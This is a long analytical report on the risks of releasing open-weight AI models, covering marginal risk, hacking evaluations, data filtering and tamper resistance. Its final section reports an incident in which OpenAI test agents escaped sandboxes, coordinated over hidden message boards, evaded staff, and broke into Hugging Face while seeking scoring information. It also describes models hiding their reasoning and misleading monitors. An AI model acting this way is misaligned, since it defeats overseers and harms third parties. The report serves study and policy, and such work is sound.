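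The closed model's result depends heavily on its filters. If they blocked 95 per cent of attempts instead of 99, the closed model would have 500 successes, more than the open model at either misuse rate. Small filter failures matter a great deal with a billion users, which is one reason large developers spend so much on monitoring. The open model's result depends most on its number of users. To match the 100 successes the closed model has when its filters block 99 per cent of attempts, the open model would need about 1.1 million users at the higher misuse rate, or about 11 million at the lower. A small developer can pass either figure without hiring anyone if its free model becomes popular.

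Severity can reverse the ranking again, because a convincing scam email and working instructions for a pathogen each count as one success in the table. If the closed model is more capable and each success with it does five times as much damage, 100 successes with it do as much damage as 500 with the open model. Price also affects the rate of attempts, since an attacker can afford more failures when each run costs less. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

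The yearly totals also leave out what happens after somebody notices the problem. Suppose both developers learn after a month that their models help with a certain crime. The closed developer withdraws its model, which has by then enabled about eight successful crimes. The open developer can publish a warning and a safer version, but people who want the old version keep it, and the 450 successful crimes a year continue for as long as the old copies are useful.

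### Marginal risk

Some of those 450 people would have managed without the model, perhaps by using an older model or a search engine, or by hiring a criminal. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools.

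Kapoor and colleagues set out steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. The assessor first names a specific threat, including who would carry it out and how, then establishes the level of that risk without open models and the defences that already exist. The assessor next looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states what remains uncertain. When Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier misuse research against these steps, they found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several of the most discussed threats, including bioweapons and cyberattacks. For example, a study showing that a chatbot gives information about a virus proves little unless it also checks what a person could learn from the internet alone.

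In their own trial assessments, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made such pictures much easier to produce and good defences were lacking. The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024, when models were far worse at hacking. It is therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026, though the method used to reach it holds up better.

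The method can greatly reduce the open model's total in the invented example. If 400 of the 450 people could have done the same thing with an older open model, the new release adds 50. The same deduction applies to the closed model, which adds 10 if 90 of its 100 successful users had an alternative.

But a release can also add harm that the table doesn't include. The closed model's filters stopped 9,900 attempts. If a tenth of the people behind them move to the new open model, which blocks 10 per cent of what they try, another 891 attempts succeed, nearly twice the open model's original total. The same safeguards on a closed model prevent less harm once an equally capable open model is available.

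If an equally capable open model was already available, those people would have moved to that one, and the new release adds almost no risk. The added risk therefore comes mostly from the first open release at each new level of ability. This favors small developers that follow others, but not those that reach a new level first. Apertus is a good example of a follower, since models with far more dangerous skills were free to download before it came out.

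Measuring only marginal risk can miss small increases that add up over many releases. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully report a low marginal risk, yet after ten releases the public can download a model that nobody would have approved in one step. Assessors can guard against this by also comparing the new model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do two years earlier.

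### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a powerful model, as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared the model's hacking skills with those of closed rivals. They published their first results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

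The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code in web pages, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into an attack. The early stages include making the program crash. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. A model can earn a fair score from the early stages without completing an attack.

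The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated break-in at a company with about 20 computers on four connected networks. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens of text each. UK AISI and CAISI give rounded ExploitBench scores, and The Decoder gives the exact ones.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
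| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into a complete attack | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in the simulated break-in | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the break-in | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure their underlying capabilities. Ordinary customers get versions with the safeguards on, so a criminal with a paid account would get less from the American models than their scores in the table suggest. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The test doesn't measure how many real attackers the American filters would have blocked, which is needed to estimate the third factor in the formula.

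A better way to judge marginal risk is to compare Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking before it. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the break-in on average. Kimi K3 scored eight percentage points higher and got six steps further. Its release therefore added moderately to the hacking capability available to the public, although it is worrying that the model completed the break-in in one of ten attempts.

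The results are preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated company had no staff or software defending it, and its designers had deliberately built in a way to complete the attack. The models were not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in, but the tests don't show whether it could attack a well-defended network, such as a bank's.

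Attackers have begun to use such tools outside the laboratory. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. An agent is software that directs a model, and open-source agents can often run on closed models too, so this finding alone doesn't prove that the attackers used an open-weight model.

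### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models reach each level of ability some months after closed ones, the public has those months to prepare. Researchers measure the delay by finding the date when a closed model first matched an open model's score.

Most recent estimates put open models about four months behind the best closed models in general ability. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the gap from January to May 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla got about 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks models can handle. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a third index and finds large differences between developers. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Amazon is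 much richer than Moonshot, so money alone doesn't explain which developers are closest to the frontier.

The delay may be longer for hacking. In July 2026 UK AISI put it at four to seven months, after comparing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimates a delay at the upper end of that range for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2.

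It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. UK AISI had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests the gap narrowed. Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The gap also grows each day until somebody publishes a better open model, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days had become 93 by 3 December. Closed models can improve in jumps. In April 2026, UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had ever measured, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warned that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match them.

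All these estimates measure the delay from when a closed model becomes public. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the true delay is longer, but only the companies and the people they give access to can use the models during the extra time.

### What defenders can do with the delay

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how much defenders can gain from getting a model before attackers do. From April 2026 the company gave Mythos, for defensive work only, to a group of invited organisations that grew to about 200 and included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By late May, SecureWorld reports, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. A developer that publishes its model's weights can give defenders a similar head start only by running such a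 scheme before publication, because attackers can get the model as soon as the weights are public.

Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the repair. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studied this interval for the Firefox browser. Firefox is open source, so anyone can see its developers' repairs before ordinary users get the update. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3, a model six or seven months behind the best, repairs that were public but had not yet reached users. For six successive releases of the browser, the model worked out what each repair was for and built an attack that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. A long delay between closed and open models helps a company that updates its software in days much more than one that takes a year.

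People who run open models disagree with safety researchers over whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July intrusion. Henry Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a gang that extorts money from hospitals can change its methods in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly. Both may be right about different victims, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model overnight and most hospitals don't.

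Waiting for access also puts smaller organisations at a disadvantage. The 200 organisations in Project Glasswing were mostly well placed to defend themselves already, while a town council or a small charity had no chance of an invitation. An open model eventually reaches both these smaller organisations and attackers. A staged release could narrow the gap if the developer gave early access to the people who maintain widely used free software, since their repairs protect everyone who installs them.

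### Whether anyone can take a model back

In Anthropic's statement, Amodei objected that nobody can withdraw open weights. Krikorian replied that when a company cuts off access, it affects only that company's customers. He added that the developers of the best open models mostly work outside the US government's reach, and that two million open models are already on Hugging Face. In his view, nobody could shut them all off from a single place.

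Amodei accepts part of this. He agrees that a rule for law-abiding customers won't stop a criminal who can use another model. He opposes a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models because, he writes, legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

Amodei and Krikorian disagree about the risk from criminals. Some of the people Amodei fears have been Anthropic customers, including those whose accounts it banned over work that could support biological weapons. Losing access is a real obstacle for them if no other model is as good, but a minor nuisance if an open model is. Krikorian's reply is therefore about how much risk an open model adds, and it is strongest where open models have already caught up. It doesn't justify publishing the first model with a dangerous ability, because until that model is published, the contract with the customer does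 restrict who can use the ability.

A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, but one that holds them back for four months can still publish them in the fifth, using whatever it has learned. If the model turns out to be harmless, the delay has deprived researchers and small businesses of a few months' use, whereas a developer that has already published a dangerous model has no remedy. Waiting is more useful the less anyone knows about the model, and of little use once good tests have found no problems.

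*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, an open-weight developer, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking skills. Z.ai used temporary restrictions in the meantime, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest models for cybersecurity work. By October, Epoch AI was listing GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking, and Ament and colleagues were using it to attack Firefox. The delay gave defenders some warning before the restrictions ended. If developers can build safeguards into the weights that survive release, the choice between releasing and withholding weights would be less stark.

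### Models that nobody has released

Users of closed models complain, compare notes and sometimes contact journalists, but a model that exists only inside a company has no outside users to do this. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that more than two dozen sources saw a dangerously fast-growing gap between what AI can do and what people can control.

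Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that employees were worried because the strongest models have learned to get the reward by cheating, which can include getting round safety restrictions. The models also increasingly hide their reasoning and give misleading explanations to the people who monitor them. Some employees think their companies can fix these problems, and others want training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

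These fears come from unnamed people, and outsiders can't test the models they describe. But the sources are numerous and familiar with internal discussions, and the companies didn't dispute the substance in their published replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that the Axios report connects unreleased models with serious incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

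The companies rely on such models for daily work. In August Anthropic described a model it called Model 2 that was better than its public models at many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used Model 2 heavily for programming, producing data and tasks that a model does by itself, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it.

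The formula for misuse fits this situation badly, because the users are employees and few of them intend harm. The danger comes from what the model does while it works, so the number of tasks matters more than the number of users. Suppose a company's agents carry out ten million tasks in a year and do something seriously harmful in one task per million, and monitors miss half of these cases. That makes five serious incidents from a model with no public users. If one of them is an attack on another company's computers or the theft of the model's weights, the harm can spread outside the company even though it never decided to release the model.

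For now, this danger comes mostly from large developers, because they have the strongest models. A small developer whose best model is months behind poses less risk through its internal work, but it would lose that advantage if it caught up. Publishing weights wouldn't help at that point, because the risky period comes before publication. The developer would need published rules for what its staff may do with a model still in training, and an outside body with the power to enforce them.

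Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has suggested that public release should no longer be the main safety checkpoint. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that she wants a technically capable government agency that deals with companies over what they are building and how they test it. Most developers, large and small, still time their safety checks around release. The Apertus team made its manual review a condition of release, which is adequate for a model too weak to do much damage in the laboratory. A more capable successor would need a review before the team started using it.

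## Safeguards that must work after release

A closed model's filters, monitoring and account controls run on its developer's computers. A downloaded file of weights contains none of them, so anyone who runs the model elsewhere runs it without these safeguards.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | Separate programs | Work only if the new operator installs them |
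| Monitoring and account bans | The developer's service | Stop, unless a hosting company runs its own |
| Labels on AI-made text and images | Usually the service | Disappear; users can often remove labels built into the weights |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Stay until someone trains them away |
| Missing knowledge | The weights | Stays missing until someone teaches it or supplies it in a document |
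| Marks that identify the model | The weights | Help to trace copies, but common alterations can erase them |

Developers can publish a filter along with the weights. Anyone can switch it off, but Tse and colleagues point out that it still prevents accidents, deters unskilled users and gives businesses a starting point for their own protections. Against a determined attacker, a developer can rely only on what the weights contain or lack.

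### Why trained refusals are weak

Training a model to refuse questions about a subject such as poisons changes how it answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so further training can bring the answers back. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that are harder to undo, either by making the model "unlearn" a subject or by simulating attacks during training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that the best of these methods held for only several hundred steps of further training when independent researchers attacked them. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights, based on a batch of examples. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

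Researchers measure a safeguard's tamper resistance by how much further training it survives. Surviving several hundred steps is weak resistance, because an attacker who can run a hundred can usually run thousands. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker can undo any safeguard in the weights with enough further training, so the realistic aim is to make removal slow, expensive or difficult.

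### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also avoid teaching the model dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-weight language model from scratch, using the same design as Pythia. Each version learned from 550 billion tokens of text, but for some versions the team first removed documents related to biological weapons.

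To build the filter, the team had another AI model pick out specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers on threat-related biology, then narrowed these to 6,178. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 per cent of documents in the main training stage and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. The weak filter used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents from the final stage and keep those it judged harmless, which reduced the share removed there to 5 per cent. In a test, the word list caught 98 per cent of relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

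The team measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to bioweapons but safe to publish. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, when random guessing should score 25, so the team dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the answer options alone. That left 868. In a second version of the test, the model judged each answer separately and could not compare the options.

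| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Threat-related questions, answers judged separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, a broad exam) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The strongly filtered model did no better than chance on the second version of the questions. It scored 1.7 percentage points lower on general knowledge and half a point lower on the general average. The weakly filtered model lost almost nothing on general knowledge, and its general average rose. Filtering therefore did little harm to ordinary ability on these tests, although they might miss damage in narrower subjects.

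The team then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been filtered out. After 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of threat-related papers, the models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models' resistance, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up.

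This was a large improvement on several hundred steps, but the whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker could continue longer at little extra cost. They think finding good training material would be the harder part. WMDP's tests and collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would also need expert knowledge. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how good such a collection would have to be.

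Filtering failed when the testers gave the model a document that contained the answer. The filtered models could read a scientific abstract and answer questions about it almost as well as other models. This matters more now that many models can search the web. Someone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model's help, so the added danger may be limited. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using such documents, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied documents at the same time.

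Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. Other researchers found that removing abusive text from training data sometimes made models easier to trick. A model needs precise knowledge to explain a laboratory procedure but very little to write abuse. When O'Brien and colleagues also added false documents about biology to the training data, the filtered models often scored higher on the threat-related questions.

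The models in the experiment were weak even by 2025 standards. They handled only text, hadn't been trained as chatbots, and took roughly 1/280 of the computing used to train the larger model in the first Apertus release. The experiment doesn't show that filtering would work as well on a leading model, which might piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless sources.

Filtering training data also exposes a conflict between transparency and safety. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but held back the filtered data as a precaution. If good training material is the attacker's main obstacle, a fully open developer that published every document it removed would be supplying that material. The developer can instead publish only the filter's rules and error rates, but outsiders then have to trust that it applied those rules. Cryptographic proofs might one day let a developer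 show that it left out certain data without revealing the data, but Casper and colleagues report that such proofs take far too much computing for models with billions of weights.

### What has followed Deep Ignorance

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a later, more precise method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless article can stay in the training data without its dangerous passages. This gave a better balance between blocking a subject and preserving other abilities, and it worked better as models grew. The researchers warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn from the few examples the filter misses.

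EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus, has tried adding a second safeguard. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the documents with the most medical content from a collection of web pages, cutting up to a fifth of its text. During training, they followed every 50 ordinary steps with one reversed step, which made the model worse at predicting a selection of the removed documents.

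They next measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about a billion weights, a model with filtering alone needed 100,000 tokens, while a model with both layers needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so the method may improve with scale. It reduced general ability only slightly, though it did some damage to performance in the neighbouring subject of biology.

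Two million tokens is still only a few hundred scientific papers, and every model eventually caught up. These figures are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests measured different things. A model can probably learn to predict the style of medical writing well before it learns many medical facts. Glarou and Jaggi also caution that their result may not hold for larger models or for dangerous knowledge.

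### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer can also test how dangerous its model becomes once someone has altered it, as OpenAI did before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and at least $1 million of computing who could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers made altered copies of the model: one that no longer refused requests, one trained to be as good as possible at threat-related biology, and one trained to hack.

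They compared these copies with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its abilities. The biology copy scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, took part in four more tests. On these, the copy roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek's R1 by three to five points. Training for hacking hardly helped, and none of the models could break into any of the simulated networks without hints.

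OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small, and OpenAI published the weights.

The test has some weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Their training material was limited, and they didn't try training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also altered only their own model, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with rival models. If so, gpt-oss-120b added even less risk than they thought. The hacking result was soon out of date. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a different simulated break-in in one of ten attempts.

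OpenAI had also halved the amount of biology text in several of its training collections. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with a similar model trained on the full amount, they found no clear effect. A model can often learn a fact from the half that remains, so this result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, whose strong filter removed nearly all the relevant documents.

### What each project needed

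| | O'Brien and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 authors, three from EleutherAI and seven from the UK institute | 5 authors, with help or comments from about 30 named colleagues |
| Computing | A $476,000 contract for all the main training runs, on 128 chips | Cost not published |
| Expert help | Public questions and papers that specialists had already assembled | SecureBio's tests, data made with the firm Gryphon Scientific, and 12 biologists with doctorates for comparison |
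| Other help | Donated chips and a British public supercomputer | OpenAI's own training methods and private data |

A small developer can afford the filtering. Most of the $476,000 went on training models from scratch so the team could compare them, which an ordinary developer wouldn't need to do. The filter that needed the most computing added only 0.83 per cent to the computing for one training run. The same share of Apertus's computing cost would be between about $300,000 and $830,000.

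OpenAI's test is harder to copy because its value depends on the skill of the attack. If a team with few engineers and no biologists fails to make its model dangerous, the model may be safe or the attack may have been poor. A failed attack by a rich developer is better evidence that the model is safe. Small developers can partly make up for this by giving outside specialists the weights before release, as the Apertus team did with version 1.5. This early access is more useful if the specialists are allowed to alter the model as well as prompt it.

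Testers should also specify what kind of attacker they have in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, found that developers often leave this vague. Zhang proposes describing each imagined attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing starts. A model that is no use to a lone amateur may still help a trained team with a year to spare, so readers can learn little from a published result unless they know which attacker the testers assumed.

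### Releasing in stages

A developer has options between publishing a model and keeping it closed. It can give the model to trusted testers, then offer it through a monitored service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 roughly this way. Selected security partners tested the model under controlled conditions, more users then got access through Z.ai's service, and the company published the weights after it finished its safety tests.

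Each stage of a staged release shows the developer how people use the model while there is still time to repair a safeguard or cancel the release. Staging works less well against patient attackers, who can behave during the monitored period and wait for the weights to be released. It also costs money, because a small developer that would otherwise upload a file has to run a service or find a company to run one.

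Engineers have also proposed technical compromises between releasing a model openly and keeping it closed. A developer could publish most of a model but keep a few layers on its own server, so that nobody could run the model without its permission. According to Casper and colleagues, this slows down every answer, and nobody knows how easily attackers could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model. Encryption could also let the developer keep control, but current methods only work on models with at most tens of millions of weights. Developers could also train a model so that a dangerous skill sits in a separate part, then remove that part before release. Tse and colleagues note that this has worked only at small scale.

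*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes that the degree of openness depend on how well a developer has demonstrated a model's safety. It also identifies the main weakness of leaving this to each company, which is that one developer can publish, with hardly any testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

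Withholding the weights is the surest safeguard, because an attacker would have to steal them or rebuild the model. But it also prevents the independent inspection that the case for small, open developers depends on. Giving selected researchers access preserves some of that inspection, provided the developer doesn't choose only researchers it likes.

### Why open weights need earlier warnings

Concordia AI and Z.ai published their framework for these decisions in November 2026. It adapts an earlier framework, written for AI models in general, which assumed that a developer could still monitor or withdraw its model after release. Tse and colleagues divide the work into six stages:

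1. **Identification:** list the ways in which people could misuse the model or cause accidents with it.
2. **Thresholds:** decide which outcomes are unacceptable ("red lines") and which signs should give early warning of them ("yellow lines").
3. **Analysis:** test the model, including altered copies, and compare it with what is already available.
4. **Evaluation:** place it in a green, yellow or red zone, which lead to full release, restricted or staged release, and no release.
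5. **Mitigation:** reduce the risk, mainly through measures taken before release.
6. **Governance:** decide who is responsible, document the decisions and let outsiders examine them.

A developer sets the thresholds by considering four dimensions together. The deployment environment is where people will run the model and under what supervision. The threat source is who or what might cause harm, from a criminal to a careless operator. The enabling capability is the skill that makes a particular harm possible. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, which improves, for example, when companies that make DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together could cause more harm than society can absorb.

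Publishing a model's weights increases the risk of misuse because people can run the model anywhere, without supervision. Every kind of attacker gets it at once, and a professional team can remove the safeguards and share the result with unskilled attackers. The risk also depends on the most that a well-equipped attacker could get the model to do, which may be more than the developer's own version can do. Open weights help with resilience because defenders get the model too, but they may need time to put it to use.

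A developer that publishes a model's weights needs an earlier warning than one that keeps them closed. Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on a test. Further training could add 10 points, and better tools could add another 5 in the years after release. A developer that publishes the weights should then stop at 65. The developer of a closed model can wait until nearer 80, because it can restrict the service as the score rises.

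The framework doesn't specify how much earlier the warning should come. It requires an overall judgement, which two honest developers could make differently and a less honest one could skew in its own favour. Z.ai also helped write the rules it will apply to its own models. The framework would be easier to enforce if each developer published its threshold before testing, as OpenAI did with its High level.

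Its scope is also narrow. Tse and colleagues leave out the risk of people losing control of an AI system because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. They would add this risk if such evidence appeared.

### What open developers report

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, from choosing training data to tracing altered copies of a model. Nobody knows, for example, how to filter out offensive hacking without also removing the knowledge that defenders need, or which alterations a developer must test before calling a model safe. Current tools cannot perform even a basic check across the thousands of altered models already online.

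They also read the technical reports for ten organisations' most downloaded open-weight models of 2025, as of October that year, to see which safeguards the developers described.

| Safeguard | Developers that mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing deliberately altered copies | 1 of 10 (OpenAI) |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 of 10 |
| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
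| Ways to trace the model and its copies | 0 of 10 |

The six that mentioned training data were Alibaba, Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, IBM and Microsoft, all very large companies. The four that mentioned none of the safeguards were LG, DeepSeek, Z.ai and a university research group, and of these only LG is very large. This pattern is weak because it rests on only ten developers, but it supports the critics of small developers. A developer may have done work that it didn't report, and two of the six, Alibaba and Google, wrote no more than three sentences.

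A small developer could easily improve on this, since describing a filter takes little work once someone has built it. Casper and colleagues think incentives are the larger problem, because a company that spends money on a tamper-resistant model gets little in return. Companies can still change their practices quickly. Z.ai's 2025 report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards, and a year later the company released GLM-5.3 in stages.

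## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The developer of a closed model can filter and monitor its use, but only when it turns those safeguards on. In July 2026 OpenAI tested some of its models with reduced safeguards, and the models escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a much smaller company that hosts open models and datasets. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, disclosed it and began investigating it with an open-weight model before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

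### From the first warnings to the break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off virtual computers, and had no direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but a research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the intrusion.

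The trouble had begun in training two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note in a shared service that supplied agents with software, asking the others for the file. Other agents found the note and began using the service as a message board. By 26 May they had also found a way to reach the internet through it.

In its technical report, OpenAI describes three occasions when staff saw part of what was happening. In late May an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the software service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board, and the tests resumed on 7 July.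 The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand its importance.

By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. A few agents wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part.

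The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and within 13 hours had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Their last recorded action was on 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut their network access. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary of the damage. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seem connected to ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models that the public downloads.

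Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for information about how the test was scored, not for the answers, as both companies had thought at first. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check for this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

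### How the companies made the connection

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had gained administrator access to part of the company's research systems. The staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among the files these agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI, according to a Reuters account summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI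 agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

### Why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 logged events to find out what the agents had done. It started with commercial closed models. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

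The company switched to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released only a month earlier, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. The model also helped decode material that the agents had scrambled. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed passwords and keys that the investigators recovered after decoding. The decoding mattered because a company can't be sure it has replaced every stolen key unless it knows which ones were taken.

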